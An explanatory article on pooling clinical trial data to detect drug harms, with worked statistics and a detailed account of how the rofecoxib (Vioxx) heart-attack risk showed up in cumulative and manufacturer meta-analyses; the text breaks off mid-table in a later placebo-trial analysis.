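# Pooling sponsors' trial data to detect harms that single trials missed

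## Why one trial can miss a harm, and how pooling finds it

Pooling, which statisticians call meta-analysis, combines the results of several trials of the same drug, or class of drugs, to estimate its effects more precisely than one trial allows. In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to the drug or to a control treatment (a placebo or an older drug), then count what happens in each group. The company that pays for the trial, called its sponsor, usually holds the data, and for a successful drug it may have data from many trials. Merck sponsored at least 18 trials of the painkiller rofecoxib in arthritis and back pain before it withdrew the drug in 2004 over the risk to patients' hearts.

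Pooling can show whether a treatment works, but because of how sponsors plan their trials, regulators use it mostly to look for harm.

### Trials sized for benefit

A sponsor recruits enough patients to show that the drug works, but investigators rarely choose a harm as the main outcome, as Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021) point out in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*. The trials that support a drug's approval are often too short and too small to detect any but the most common harms. They also tend to leave out the people most at risk, as Singh and Loke (2012) stress in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a 2026 review of the newer diabetes and weight-loss drugs, reports that many trials of these drugs excluded people with a history of pancreatitis or a high risk of suicide, so the trials provide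 little evidence about how such patients would fare.

If a drug causes a disease that almost nobody gets otherwise, a few cases will make doctors suspect the drug. Harms that also occur without the drug are harder to notice. A heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis, for example, gives the doctor no reason to blame the painkiller. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers pooling most useful for these cases, where a drug slightly raises the rate of something that happens anyway. It says so in *Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Clinical Trials* (2018), a guidance that FDA's website still marks as a draft.

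A trial can record no heart attacks at all even when the drug doubles the risk. In the rofecoxib trials, the median control group had 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). In a six-month trial with 500 people in each group, each group supplies 250 patient-years. At that rate, the control group would average 0.36 heart attacks, and the treated group, with double the risk, would average 0.73. The whole trial would average about 1.09, so the chance of recording none is e^−1.09, or about one in three.

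*Tolerability and adverse events in clinical trials of celecoxib*, a meta-analysis of company reports on a rival to rofecoxib, found that most trials had at most one heart attack. Even its broadest comparison, with more than 36,000 patients, included only 57 heart attacks.

### Ratios, intervals and the number of events

How many heart attacks would be enough? The answer needs a few definitions.

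The risk ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. If 12 of 1,000 treated patients and 5 of 1,000 controls have a heart attack, the risks are 1.2% and 0.5%, and the risk ratio is 2.4. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio makes the same comparison with odds, which are the number of people who had the event divided by the number who did not. In this example it is 12/988 divided by 5/995, or 2.42. The two ratios are nearly equal when events are rare but can differ widely when events are common. For example, risks of 60% and 30% give a risk ratio of 2 but an odds ratio of 3.5.

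Statisticians work with the natural logarithms (ln) of ratios because a halving and a doubling should cancel out, yet the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. The logs of 0.5 and 2 are −0.69 and 0.69, which average to 0, and that converts back to a ratio of 1. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) give this example in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*.

Every estimate also has a standard error, which measures its uncertainty. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the log ratio, then converting both results back to ratios, gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios compatible with the data. If that range includes 1, the result is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the drug is safe.

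For rare events, the standard error of the log ratio is close to √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. The number of patients barely affects it. Three heart attacks among 10,000 patients give about as precise an estimate of the ratio as three among 1,000.

The number of events needed follows from this. Split D events about evenly between two equal groups and the standard error is roughly 2/√D. To be reasonably sure of detecting a real effect, a sponsor needs the true log ratio to lie z₁ + z₂ standard errors away from zero. Here z₁ is 1.96, which holds false alarms to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of a significant result if the effect is real. Solving for D gives

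D = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln risk ratio)²

Schoenfeld published this formula in 1983 for the hazard ratio, which compares rates of events over time and is close to the risk ratio when events are rare. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* explains that the length of follow-up affects how many patients a sponsor must recruit, but not how many events the trial needs. Unequal groups do raise the number of events needed. The general version of the formula, given in CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations*, replaces the 4 with 1/[p(1−p)], where p is the share of patients in one group. A trial that puts four patients on the drug for every control therefore needs 56% more events than one with equal groups.

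For a doubling of risk the sum is 4 × 2.80² / 0.693², or about 65 events. At 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years in the controls and 2.90 in the treated, collecting 65 takes roughly 30,000 patient-years. Smaller increases cost far more:

| True risk ratio | Events needed (80% power) | Patient-years | Six-month trials of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 9,000 | 18 |
| 2 | 65 | 30,000 | 60 |
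| 1.5 | 191 | 105,000 | 211 |
| 1.3 | 456 | 274,000 | 547 |

*Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) applies the same formula to a trial planned around benefit, a heart-failure trial that aims to cut deaths and hospital stays by about 15%. That trial needs 1,156 events, many more than 65, but about 54% of heart-failure patients would die or be hospitalized during the follow-up, so about 2,100 patients would be enough. A sponsor can afford a trial of that size, but few sponsors will pay for 30,000 patient-years to check for a harm that nobody has yet noticed, so the events have to come from existing trials.

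### Four small trials, pooled

Most methods of meta-analysis are versions of a weighted average (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*). The analyst estimates the effect in each trial separately, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the most common version, inverse-variance weighting, a trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which makes the pooled estimate as precise as a weighted average can be.

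In this invented example, a company has run four trials of a drug, each with 1,000 people in the treated group and 1,000 in the control group, and counted heart attacks.

| Trial | Events, drug v control | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 v 1 | 3.00 | 0.31 to 28.8 | 0.75 | 9% |
| 2 | 5 v 2 | 2.50 | 0.49 to 12.9 | 1.43 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 v 4 | 2.00 | 0.60 to 6.62 | 2.68 | 32% |
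| 4 | 12 v 5 | 2.40 | 0.85 to 6.79 | 3.55 | 42% |
| Pooled | 28 v 12 | 2.33 | 1.18 to 4.57 | 8.42 | 100% |

Trial 4 illustrates how each row is calculated. The natural log of its ratio, 2.4, is 0.875. The squared standard error is 1/12 + 1/5, less a correction of 1/1,000 for each group, which makes 0.281. The weight is 1 divided by 0.281, or 3.55. To pool the trials, the analyst multiplies each trial's log ratio by its weight, adds the four products (7.11) and divides by the total weight (8.42). This gives a pooled log ratio of 0.844, which converts to a ratio of e^0.844, or 2.33. The standard error of the pooled log ratio is 1/√8.42, or 0.345. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.844 and converting the results back to ratios gives an interval of 1.18 to 4.57.

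All four intervals include 1, so someone who read the reports separately could fairly write that each trial showed no significant difference in heart attacks. The pooled interval excludes 1, so the combined data do show a significant difference.

The interval is still wide, running from an 18% increase in risk to more than a fourfold increase, and 40 events is well short of 65. If the drug exactly doubled the risk, a pool with 40 events would fail to reach significance about four times in ten, so a sponsor that pools all its data and finds nothing has not necessarily ruled out harm. Conversely, a company that recalculates the pool after every new trial raises the risk of a false alarm.

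The arithmetic of inverse-variance weighting is easy to check, but Deeks and colleagues advise against the method when events are this rare, because the standard errors that set the weights are unreliable. They recommend other weighting schemes, including the Peto method for very rare events. The choice makes little difference here, since the Mantel-Haenszel method, another of the alternatives, also gives 2.33. It matters more when a trial has no events in one group, because 1/0 is undefined and the analyst needs a workaround.

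### When the trials disagree

The calculation above uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that the drug multiplies the risk by the same amount in all four trials and that the estimates differ only by chance. A random-effects model instead allows the true ratio to vary from trial to trial around an average. It estimates this between-trial variance and adds it to each trial's own variance before calculating the weights.

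Variation of this kind, beyond what chance would produce, is called heterogeneity. The usual measure is I², the percentage of the variability in the estimates that comes from real differences between trials. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies each trial's squared distance from the pooled log ratio by the trial's weight and adds up the results to get Q. If the estimates varied only by chance, Q would on average equal the number of trials minus one. I² is the excess over that number as a percentage of Q, or zero if there is no excess. As a rough guide, Deeks and colleagues suggest that an I² below 40% might not matter and one above 75% is considerable, though the bands in the middle overlap a good deal.

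In the invented example, Q is 0.12, where chance alone would give about 3, so I² is zero and the two models give identical answers. If trial 3 is reversed, so that 4 treated patients and 8 controls had heart attacks, I² rises to 37%. The fixed-effect estimate drops to 1.50, with an interval of 0.76 to 2.94, and the random-effects estimate is 1.54, with a wider interval of 0.63 to 3.76. Both intervals include 1, so with either model, one contrary trial of moderate size is enough to make the pooled result statistically non-significant. The weights also shift, with tiny trial 1 rising from 9% of the total to 13% and trial 4 falling from 42% to 36%.

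Fixed-effect and random-effects models use similar formulas, but *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (2010) warns against treating them as interchangeable, because they rest on different assumptions about the data. A drug is unlikely to have exactly the same effect in every group of patients, which favours a random-effects model. But that model gives small trials more weight than a fixed-effect model does, and if the small trials are biased, the pooled estimate will be too. Deeks and colleagues make no general recommendation, except that nobody should choose the model by first testing for heterogeneity. According to FDA, a fixed-effect model usually gives the best chance of detecting a risk, while a random-effects model may represent the risk's size and uncertainty more accurately.

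That division seems sensible for rare harms. Deeks and colleagues similarly put finding out whether there is any signal ahead of modelling how it varies when data are sparse. But when each trial has only a handful of events, an I² of zero is weak evidence that the trials' true effects are similar. The intervals are so wide that the results can look consistent even when the true effects are quite different.

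### Each group against its own controls

The invented example doesn't need this weighting, because every trial had groups of equal size. We can divide the 28 heart attacks in all the treated groups by the 12 in all the control groups, which gives 2.33.

FDA gives a hypothetical example in which simply adding up patients and events across trials is misleading. Drugs A and B carry identical risks within each of four trials. In three of the trials, the risk is 1% on either drug. The fourth trial enrolled much sicker people, with a risk of 16.7% on either drug, and put 1,200 of them on drug A but only 300 on drug B. In the combined totals, the risk is 12.8% for drug A and 6.2% for drug B, so drug A looks twice as dangerous. This difference arises because three-quarters of the drug A patients came from the high-risk trial, compared with a third of the drug B patients.

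Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Randomisation doesn't prevent it, because randomisation makes the groups comparable only within each trial. Analysts can avoid it by comparing each treated group only with the controls from its own trial and then averaging those comparisons, as the weighted method does. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, checked how often crude totals reverse the direction of an effect. They found reversals to be uncommon, occurring in 9 of 157 meta-analyses, and in none of the nine was the effect close to significant. However, a reversal did occur in the pooled trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, where there was a serious dispute over harm.

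### Where the numbers come from

A pooled estimate also depends on whether someone counted the events properly and reported them. Analysts can get the counts from several sources, some more complete than others.

| Source | What it holds | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | The outcomes the authors chose to report | Pooling of totals per group, where the article gives them |
| Trial registry | Results the sponsor posted, often including trials it never published | The same, with fewer missing trials |
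| Regulator's file | Sponsors' submissions and the regulator's own reviews | Checks on published counts, and comparison across companies |
| Company's clinical study report | Full design, methods and results, sometimes with listings of individual patients | A fuller count of harms, and a look at how investigators defined and collected them |
| Patient-level data | A record for each participant | Recounting, reclassifying and dating every event |

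All but the last of these sources mostly supply summary data, meaning totals for each group. Journal articles supply the least detail. Authors follow rules about which harms to include, such as only those above a certain frequency, which leaves out rare harms. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Qureshi and colleagues quote an anonymous trialist whose data showed more harm in the treated group: "we ditched it because we weren't expecting it".

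*Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines* found that, for the same vaccine trials, registry entries contained 38% of the harms data in the companies' study reports, and journal articles contained 31%. The pooled risk ratios were still much the same from all three sources. This is encouraging for anyone who has only public data, but it comes from one set of vaccine trials and may not hold for other drugs. A fifth of the planned comparisons between sources also could not be made.

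Patient-level data allow an analyst to make checks that totals do not. A committee that does not know who got the drug can review each reported event and decide whether it really was a heart attack, which is called adjudication. The analyst can see whether an event happened while the patient was taking the drug or months after stopping, and whether people in one group dropped out sooner, leaving less time for their events to be counted. This takes a lot of work, because each trial records data in its own way and somebody has to reconcile the records. For outcomes that leave little room for judgement, such as death, FDA accepts that summary data may be good enough to inform a decision.

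FDA also gives weight to when the analysts made their choices. It rates a safety meta-analysis highest if it was planned before the trials began and the trials were designed to contribute data to it, which seldom happens. An analysis of existing trials ranks second if its plan was written without knowledge of the results on the harm in question. Analyses rank lowest if the analysts chose trials and outcomes after seeing the results, or used crude totals.

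Tiotropium, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, shows why the rating matters. Its manufacturer pooled 29 placebo-controlled trials and found an excess of strokes. Outside researchers then pooled 17 trials of tiotropium and a related drug, and reported a significant increase in a combined count of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Meanwhile, a single four-year trial called UPLIFT was finishing. It had fewer patients than the manufacturer's pool (5,992 against 13,544) but more patient-years (17,721 against 7,636), because the pooled trials had lasted only one to twelve months. Its investigators also planned from the start to record and adjudicate every death, including deaths among patients who had dropped out. UPLIFT did not support an increase in strokes, heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, and in 2009 FDA's advisers voted 11 to 1 that the trial had resolved the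 concern.

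## Rofecoxib: the cumulative meta-analysis of 2004

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen and naproxen. Most NSAIDs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's protection against ulcers and bleeding. Merck therefore developed a drug that blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004. In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol (2004) reported that more than 80 million patients had taken it by then and argued that Merck and the FDA could have prevented the debacle by heeding earlier warnings.

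Five weeks after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues pooled the company's trials in the order their results came out (*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, 2004). They concluded that an excess of heart attacks was visible by the end of 2000, and that the drug should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

The first clear warning came from VIGOR, a Merck trial about stomach safety, which Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. They randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib dose, 50 mg a day, was twice the maximum that FDA had approved for long-term use. Serious complications such as perforations and major bleeds affected 16 people on rofecoxib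 and 37 on naproxen. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. FDA's files listed 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a ratio of about five rather than the four in the journal article.

VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen and had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Both explanations had some biological support. Platelets, the blood cells that start clots, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clotting. Naproxen suppresses thromboxane, as aspirin does, so it might prevent heart attacks. Rofecoxib leaves thromboxane alone but reduces prostacyclin, a substance made by blood vessels that opposes clotting, so it might cause heart attacks.

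Bombardier and colleagues presented the result as a reduction in heart attacks on naproxen. The trial's planners had already foreseen a possible difference in clotting events, because older NSAIDs act on platelets, and had arranged for independent committees to review those events "for a future meta-analysis". The article also reported that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients whose medical history called for low-dose aspirin but who were not taking it. Among the other patients the difference was not significant, but this was weak reassurance because they had fewer than 20 heart attacks in total.

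Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004) recount in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* that regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted the naproxen explanation. On 7 September 2004 Merck was still faxing Australian doctors to reassure them about rofecoxib's effects on the heart. Three weeks later it withdrew the drug, because APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial in people with a history of bowel polyps, had recorded roughly twice as many cardiovascular events on rofecoxib as on placebo.

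### Building the pool

A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the pooling each time a new trial reports results. Each line of the chart gives the combined estimate from all the trials so far, so a reader can see when the confidence interval first excluded 1.

Jüni and colleagues looked for randomised trials that compared rofecoxib, at 12.5 to 50 mg a day, with placebo or another NSAID in adults with chronic muscle or joint disorders. They found 32, but could not get cardiovascular safety data for 14. The other 18, all sponsored by Merck, had 25,273 patients in total and lasted from four weeks to just over a year. Nobody outside Merck could tell whether the 14 missing trials would have raised or lowered the pooled estimate.

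The meta-analysis dated each trial's results by whichever came first: submission to FDA, presentation at a major conference or publication in a journal. This rule affects the claim that the harm was detectable in 2000, because one trial of 5,586 people reached FDA that year but did not appear in a journal until 2003. Three trial extensions that no journal had published accounted for 12 of the 64 heart attacks in the pool. FDA and Merck could have assembled this evidence as it arrived, but doctors who relied on journals did not have all of it.

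The rofecoxib groups had 52 heart attacks and the control groups 12. The pooled risk ratio was 2.24 (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 4.02), with an I² of zero. This is lower than the ratio of the raw counts, which is above 4, partly because many trials had two or three rofecoxib groups, at different doses, for each control group. It is also partly due to how Jüni and colleagues handled zero counts. They dropped comparisons with no heart attacks in either group. Where only one group had none, they added 0.5 to every count, which keeps the ratio finite and tends to pull it towards 1.

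The excess was specific to heart attacks. Strokes were about equally common in both groups (ratio 1.02, 0.54 to 1.93), and there were too few cardiovascular deaths to support a conclusion (0.79, 0.29 to 2.19). A broader count of serious cardiovascular events, which Merck had used in an earlier pooled analysis, gave a ratio of 1.55 (1.05 to 2.29).

### How much of the result is VIGOR?

The cumulative chart has 16 steps, one for each comparison that recorded a heart attack. These are the ones that matter most:

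| Latest trial added | Patients so far | Heart attacks so far | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 523 | 1 | 0.916 |
| Last before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| VIGOR | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| 6-week trial against placebo and nabumetone, another NSAID | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| 12-week trial against placebo and naproxen | 15,156 | 46 | 0.025 |
| 12-week trial against naproxen (end of 2000) | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
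| Last trial (2001) | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. Before VIGOR, there had been 16 heart attacks across nine comparisons, with no sign of an excess among patients taking rofecoxib. VIGOR more than doubled the total numbers of patients and heart attacks.

VIGOR was statistically significant on its own. It recorded 20 heart attacks against 4, a ratio of 5.0, with an interval of about 1.7 to 14.6 and a p-value near 0.003. For a broader set of cardiovascular events, Karha and Topol give a ratio of 2.38 (1.39 to 4.00) from VIGOR alone. Adding VIGOR to the earlier trials produced a weaker result (p = 0.070) because those trials had shown no excess. Anyone who pooled the trials at that point and applied the usual 5% threshold would have found less cause for alarm than someone who read VIGOR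 alone.

Another 24 heart attacks in the later trials lowered the p-value from 0.070 to 0.007. But the pooled result still depends heavily on VIGOR, which supplied 24 of the 64 events and, by the inverse-variance arithmetic, about 30% of the weight. Without VIGOR, the ratio is about 1.6, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.2, so the other trials also suggest harm but do not establish it. Carné and Cruz, two clinical pharmacologists in Barcelona, made the same criticism in their reply, *Ten lessons to be learned from the withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)*, noting that VIGOR was still the largest piece of evidence.

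### Was naproxen protecting the controls?

If naproxen prevents heart attacks, adding more trials against naproxen makes the comparison more precise but no less biased. This is a serious problem for the pooled analysis, because 44 of its 64 heart attacks came from comparisons in which naproxen was the only control.

Jüni and colleagues split the trials by type of control:

| Control | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
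|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |
| NSAID other than naproxen | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |

This is the pattern that the naproxen explanation predicts. A test of interaction, which checks whether the subgroups differ by more than chance, gave p = 0.41, and Jüni and colleagues attributed the pattern to chance. However, the test had little power. The naproxen ratio is 2.8 times the placebo ratio, with an interval from about 0.7 to 11, so the trials are compatible with both no difference between the controls and a very large one. The same pool showed no sign that the dose of rofecoxib mattered (p = 0.69). But a 2006 review of 23 observational studies, reported by Patient Care Online, found a 33% increase in cardiovascular risk at 25 mg a day and more than a doubling at higher doses.

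The placebo comparisons in the pool were too short to be informative. None lasted more than 24 weeks, because doctors cannot leave people with painful arthritis on a placebo for long. In *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?"), Andreas Moan (2005) of Merck's Norwegian subsidiary defended the company by quoting the Swedish drug agency's finding that no controlled data before APPROVe had suggested that rofecoxib differed from placebo in heart attack risk. Jüni's placebo subgroup is consistent with that finding, but also with a tripling of risk.

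Jüni and colleagues' stronger reply drew on evidence from outside the trials. They pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen users. Eight compared heart attack patients with similar people who had not had one, and three followed groups of users through medical records. Naproxen users had 0.86 times the heart attack risk of the comparison groups (0.75 to 0.99). For naproxen alone to explain the VIGOR result, it would have had to cut heart attacks by 80%. Even the lower end of VIGOR's confidence interval would have required a cut of about 40%.

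The 0.86 estimate is uncertain. The studies' results varied considerably (I² of 68%), and those funded by Merck found more protection than the rest. Four of the studies used the same British database and may have counted some patients twice. Moan objected that naproxen suppresses platelets almost completely only when patients take it strictly twice a day. In VIGOR, 99% of patients took their tablets on at least three-quarters of days, so studies of ordinary users could understate naproxen's effect in the trial.

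In April 2005, two senior FDA officials reviewed the evidence again. Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, pointed out that VIGOR could not rule out that naproxen also raised the risk, though by less than rofecoxib. Preliminary results from a trial comparing naproxen with placebo gave this possibility some support, with more deaths, heart attacks and strokes on naproxen. Some protection from naproxen remained possible, as Carné and Cruz insisted, but there was little support for an effect strong enough to explain the VIGOR result without harm from rofecoxib.

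### Who reviewed the heart attacks

Among the rofecoxib trials, the only significant subgroup difference was between trials in which an external committee reviewed the cardiovascular events and trials in which none did (p = 0.011 for interaction). The ratio was 3.88 (1.88 to 8.02) with external review and 0.79 (0.29 to 2.13) without it.

Jüni and colleagues suspected that trials without a committee had misclassified events, which can hide a real effect. Suppose a drug doubles heart attacks from 5 to 10, and investigators also record five cases of harmless chest pain as heart attacks in each group. The counts become 15 and 10, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Random errors of this kind move a ratio towards 1 but not below it.

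The trials with committees differed in other ways that could also explain the result. Five of the eight had a naproxen group, compared with one of the ten without a committee. The trials with committees were also newer. None of the trials that Merck sent to FDA in 1998 had external review, and Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) confirms that some studies predated the company's adjudication procedure. Splitting the pool by committee is therefore nearly the same as splitting it by naproxen or by date, and 64 heart attacks are too few to separate the three explanations.

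### Testing after every trial

Recalculating a pooled result after each trial makes it more likely that a significant result will arise by chance. If a drug is harmless and an analyst tests once at the 5% level, the risk of such a false alarm is 5%. Five tests on separate data would raise it to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The increase is smaller in a cumulative analysis because each test includes all the earlier data. The risk is about 14% after five equally spaced tests and about 19% after ten, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

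Statisticians developed corrections for this problem so that committees could monitor a trial while it was running. Pocock's method uses the same stricter threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method demands overwhelming evidence early on and relaxes towards the ordinary threshold. With five looks, it requires the estimate at look k to lie 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors from zero. Both methods hold the overall false-alarm risk to 5%:

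| Look | Share of planned events | p-value needed, Pocock | p-value needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Applying these thresholds to rofecoxib gives only a rough answer, because the trials finished at irregular intervals. Jüni's data span 1997 to 2001, so I treat them as five annual looks. Detecting a doubling of risk takes about 65 events. By the end of 2000 the pool had 52 (80%), and its p-value of 0.010 meets both thresholds. A stricter calculation uses the pool's actual precision, which was only about 59% of what the analysis needed because the events were split unevenly between the treatment groups and spread over many small comparisons. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold is then just under 0.008, which the pooled result narrowly misses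 in 2000 and meets in 2001. Correcting for repeated looks would therefore have delayed the signal by a year at most.

Whether to correct for repeated looks is disputed when the outcome is a harm. A false alarm can take a useful drug away from patients, and a regulator that tracked 100 harmless drugs through five looks each without correction would expect about 14 false alarms. But these corrections come from trials that stop when the result crosses the threshold, whereas an early warning of harm could just prompt the sponsor to adjudicate the events or start a larger trial. Holding back a warning until the evidence is very strong leaves more patients exposed in the meantime. A looser threshold for investigating a drug than for withdrawing it seems reasonable, provided the regulator sets both before seeing the data.

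### Choosing what to pool after the fact

Jüni and colleagues pooled rofecoxib trials, with heart attacks as the main outcome, after VIGOR had shown an excess of heart attacks and Merck had withdrawn the drug. Correcting for repeated looks at the data does not fix the problem of starting from a known result. On the FDA's later scale, this is the weakest kind of safety meta-analysis. Three of the team had also questioned in print, in 2002, whether a protective effect of naproxen explained the VIGOR result.

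Choosing heart attacks as the outcome gave a larger relative risk (2.24) than the broader count of events did (1.55), though both were significant. The choice of patients also mattered, because Jüni and colleagues restricted the pool to muscle and joint disorders. This left out Merck's trials in Alzheimer's disease, which were placebo-controlled and much longer than the placebo comparisons in the pool. According to Jenkins and Seligman, two of those trials found no significant difference in cardiovascular events. Jüni and colleagues acknowledged the omission and explained that the Alzheimer's results were more recent and, unlike the arthritis data, were not in the FDA files. The one Alzheimer's trial with published heart attack counts had three among 122 people on rofecoxib and one among 229 on naproxen or placebo.

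Carné and Cruz called it "unfair" to carry out a cumulative meta-analysis after a drug had been withdrawn. They argued that regulators weigh many kinds of evidence, including laboratory work and doctors' reports, and never decide on pooled trials alone. They added that the same kind of analysis, applied to stomach bleeding, would probably have led years earlier to the withdrawal of several older NSAIDs, such as piroxicam, which studies had linked to a 10- to 15-fold increase in the odds of serious bleeding. Unfairness to Merck has no bearing on whether the heart attacks happened, but the piroxicam comparison shows that a raised risk ratio had not been enough to remove a painkiller from the market.

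### From a signal to a withdrawal

In 2004 Merck said that withdrawing rofecoxib was the responsible course, given the questions raised by the data and the availability of other treatments. Jüni and colleagues argued that, by the same reasoning, withdrawal would have been responsible several years earlier.

That step needs more than a risk ratio, because rofecoxib also prevented harm. In VIGOR, the rofecoxib group had about four more heart attacks per 1,000 patients than the naproxen group, and about five fewer serious stomach complications. The balance depends on who is taking the drug. In the trials, a baseline heart attack risk of 1.45 per 1,000 patient-years and a risk ratio of 2.24 imply one extra heart attack for every 556 people treated for a year. But in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, more than 40% of middle-aged and elderly rofecoxib users had a history of cardiovascular disease,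 and the heart attack risk was eight times as high as in the trials. Jüni and colleagues calculated that if the ratio held for these users, there would be one extra heart attack for every 70 treated for a year.

These figures would have supported a strong warning for heart patients, and a placebo-controlled trial to measure the risk, well before they were strong enough to justify withdrawing the drug. The FDA added cardiovascular information to the label in April 2002, including advice to use caution in patients with ischaemic heart disease.

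After APPROVe, experts still disagreed about withdrawing rofecoxib. In February 2005, FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 to let it back on the market, as Pharmafile's *FDA panel clears Vioxx return to market* (2005) reported. Ten of the advisers had recently consulted for companies that made drugs of this type, and nine of those ten voted for its return. Relias Media's *FDA panelists stop short of removing pain killers from market* reported that the vote would have been 14 to 8 against without those ten.

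## Rofecoxib: what the manufacturer's own trial data showed

Merck pooled its trials while rofecoxib was on sale. According to *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, the company's researchers first combined the cardiovascular results with data up to September 2000 and last updated the pool with data up to June 2003. They saw no discernible difference between rofecoxib and placebo. In 2009, outside researchers pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials and found a 43% increase in cardiovascular events and deaths. Both teams had patient-level data, so their results differed because of which trials they included, which events they counted and when they stopped counting.

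### Merck's pools of 2001 and 2002

*Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib* (Konstam, Weir and colleagues, 2001) combined 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients and 14,000 patient-years. Five of its authors worked for Merck. Its composite outcome counted patients who had a non-fatal heart attack or a non-fatal stroke, or who died from cardiovascular causes, bleeding or unknown causes.

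| Rofecoxib compared with | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.38 |
| NSAIDs other than naproxen | 0.79 | 0.40 to 1.55 |
| Naproxen | 1.69 | 1.07 to 2.69 |

Konstam and colleagues concluded that naproxen was probably protecting the people who took it.

A second pooled analysis by Merck included no naproxen trials. *Comparison of cardiovascular thrombotic events in patients with osteoarthritis treated with Rofecoxib* (Reicin, Shapiro and colleagues, 2002) combined eight trials with 5,435 people and counted any clot in an artery or vein. In the trials with a placebo group, there were 2.71 events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 2.57 on placebo. In the trials against ibuprofen, diclofenac or nabumetone, the rates were 1.93 on rofecoxib and 2.27 on the older drugs. But half the patients took their treatment for three and a half months or less,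 so these trials provided little evidence about long-term use.

Jüni and colleagues, whose 2004 pooled analysis found more than a doubling of heart attacks, suggested three reasons why Merck's researchers had found a lower risk. One was that Merck's analysts might have combined patients across trials without comparing each trial's treated group with its own controls, which can produce Simpson's paradox. Jüni's group did not demonstrate that this had happened. Another was that some of the events had never been independently adjudicated.

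The remaining explanation was the composite outcome. Suppose a drug doubles heart attacks from 6 to 12 but leaves strokes and other deaths at a combined 12 in each group. The composite then rises from 18 events to 24, a ratio of only 1.33. It includes more events in total (42 instead of 18), but detecting a ratio of 1.33 takes about 379 events, compared with 65 for a doubling. A sponsor who relied on the composite would need about two and a half times as many patients to detect the same harm.

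The two teams' results differed less than their conclusions. Both found no excess of heart attacks with rofecoxib compared with placebo. But Jüni's group combined all the controls, whereas Merck's researchers kept them separate and interpreted the naproxen result as a sign that naproxen protected against heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues also concluded that a pooled analysis of patient-level data is not always better than one based on published totals.

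### Thirty trials against placebo

Lawsuits over rofecoxib later gave outsiders access to Merck's patient-level data. Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and five colleagues used the data for a new cumulative analysis, which the school announced in *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. The analysis covered all 30 randomised, placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib that Merck had conducted before September 2004. These trials included 20,152 people, used doses of 12.5 to 50 mg, and lasted from four weeks to four years.

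Their outcome was death from any cause or a cardiovascular thromboembolic event, meaning one caused by a clot, such as a heart attack or most strokes. They counted events as the trial investigators reported them, without requiring confirmation by an adjudication committee.

| Data available by | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 (21 trials complete) | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
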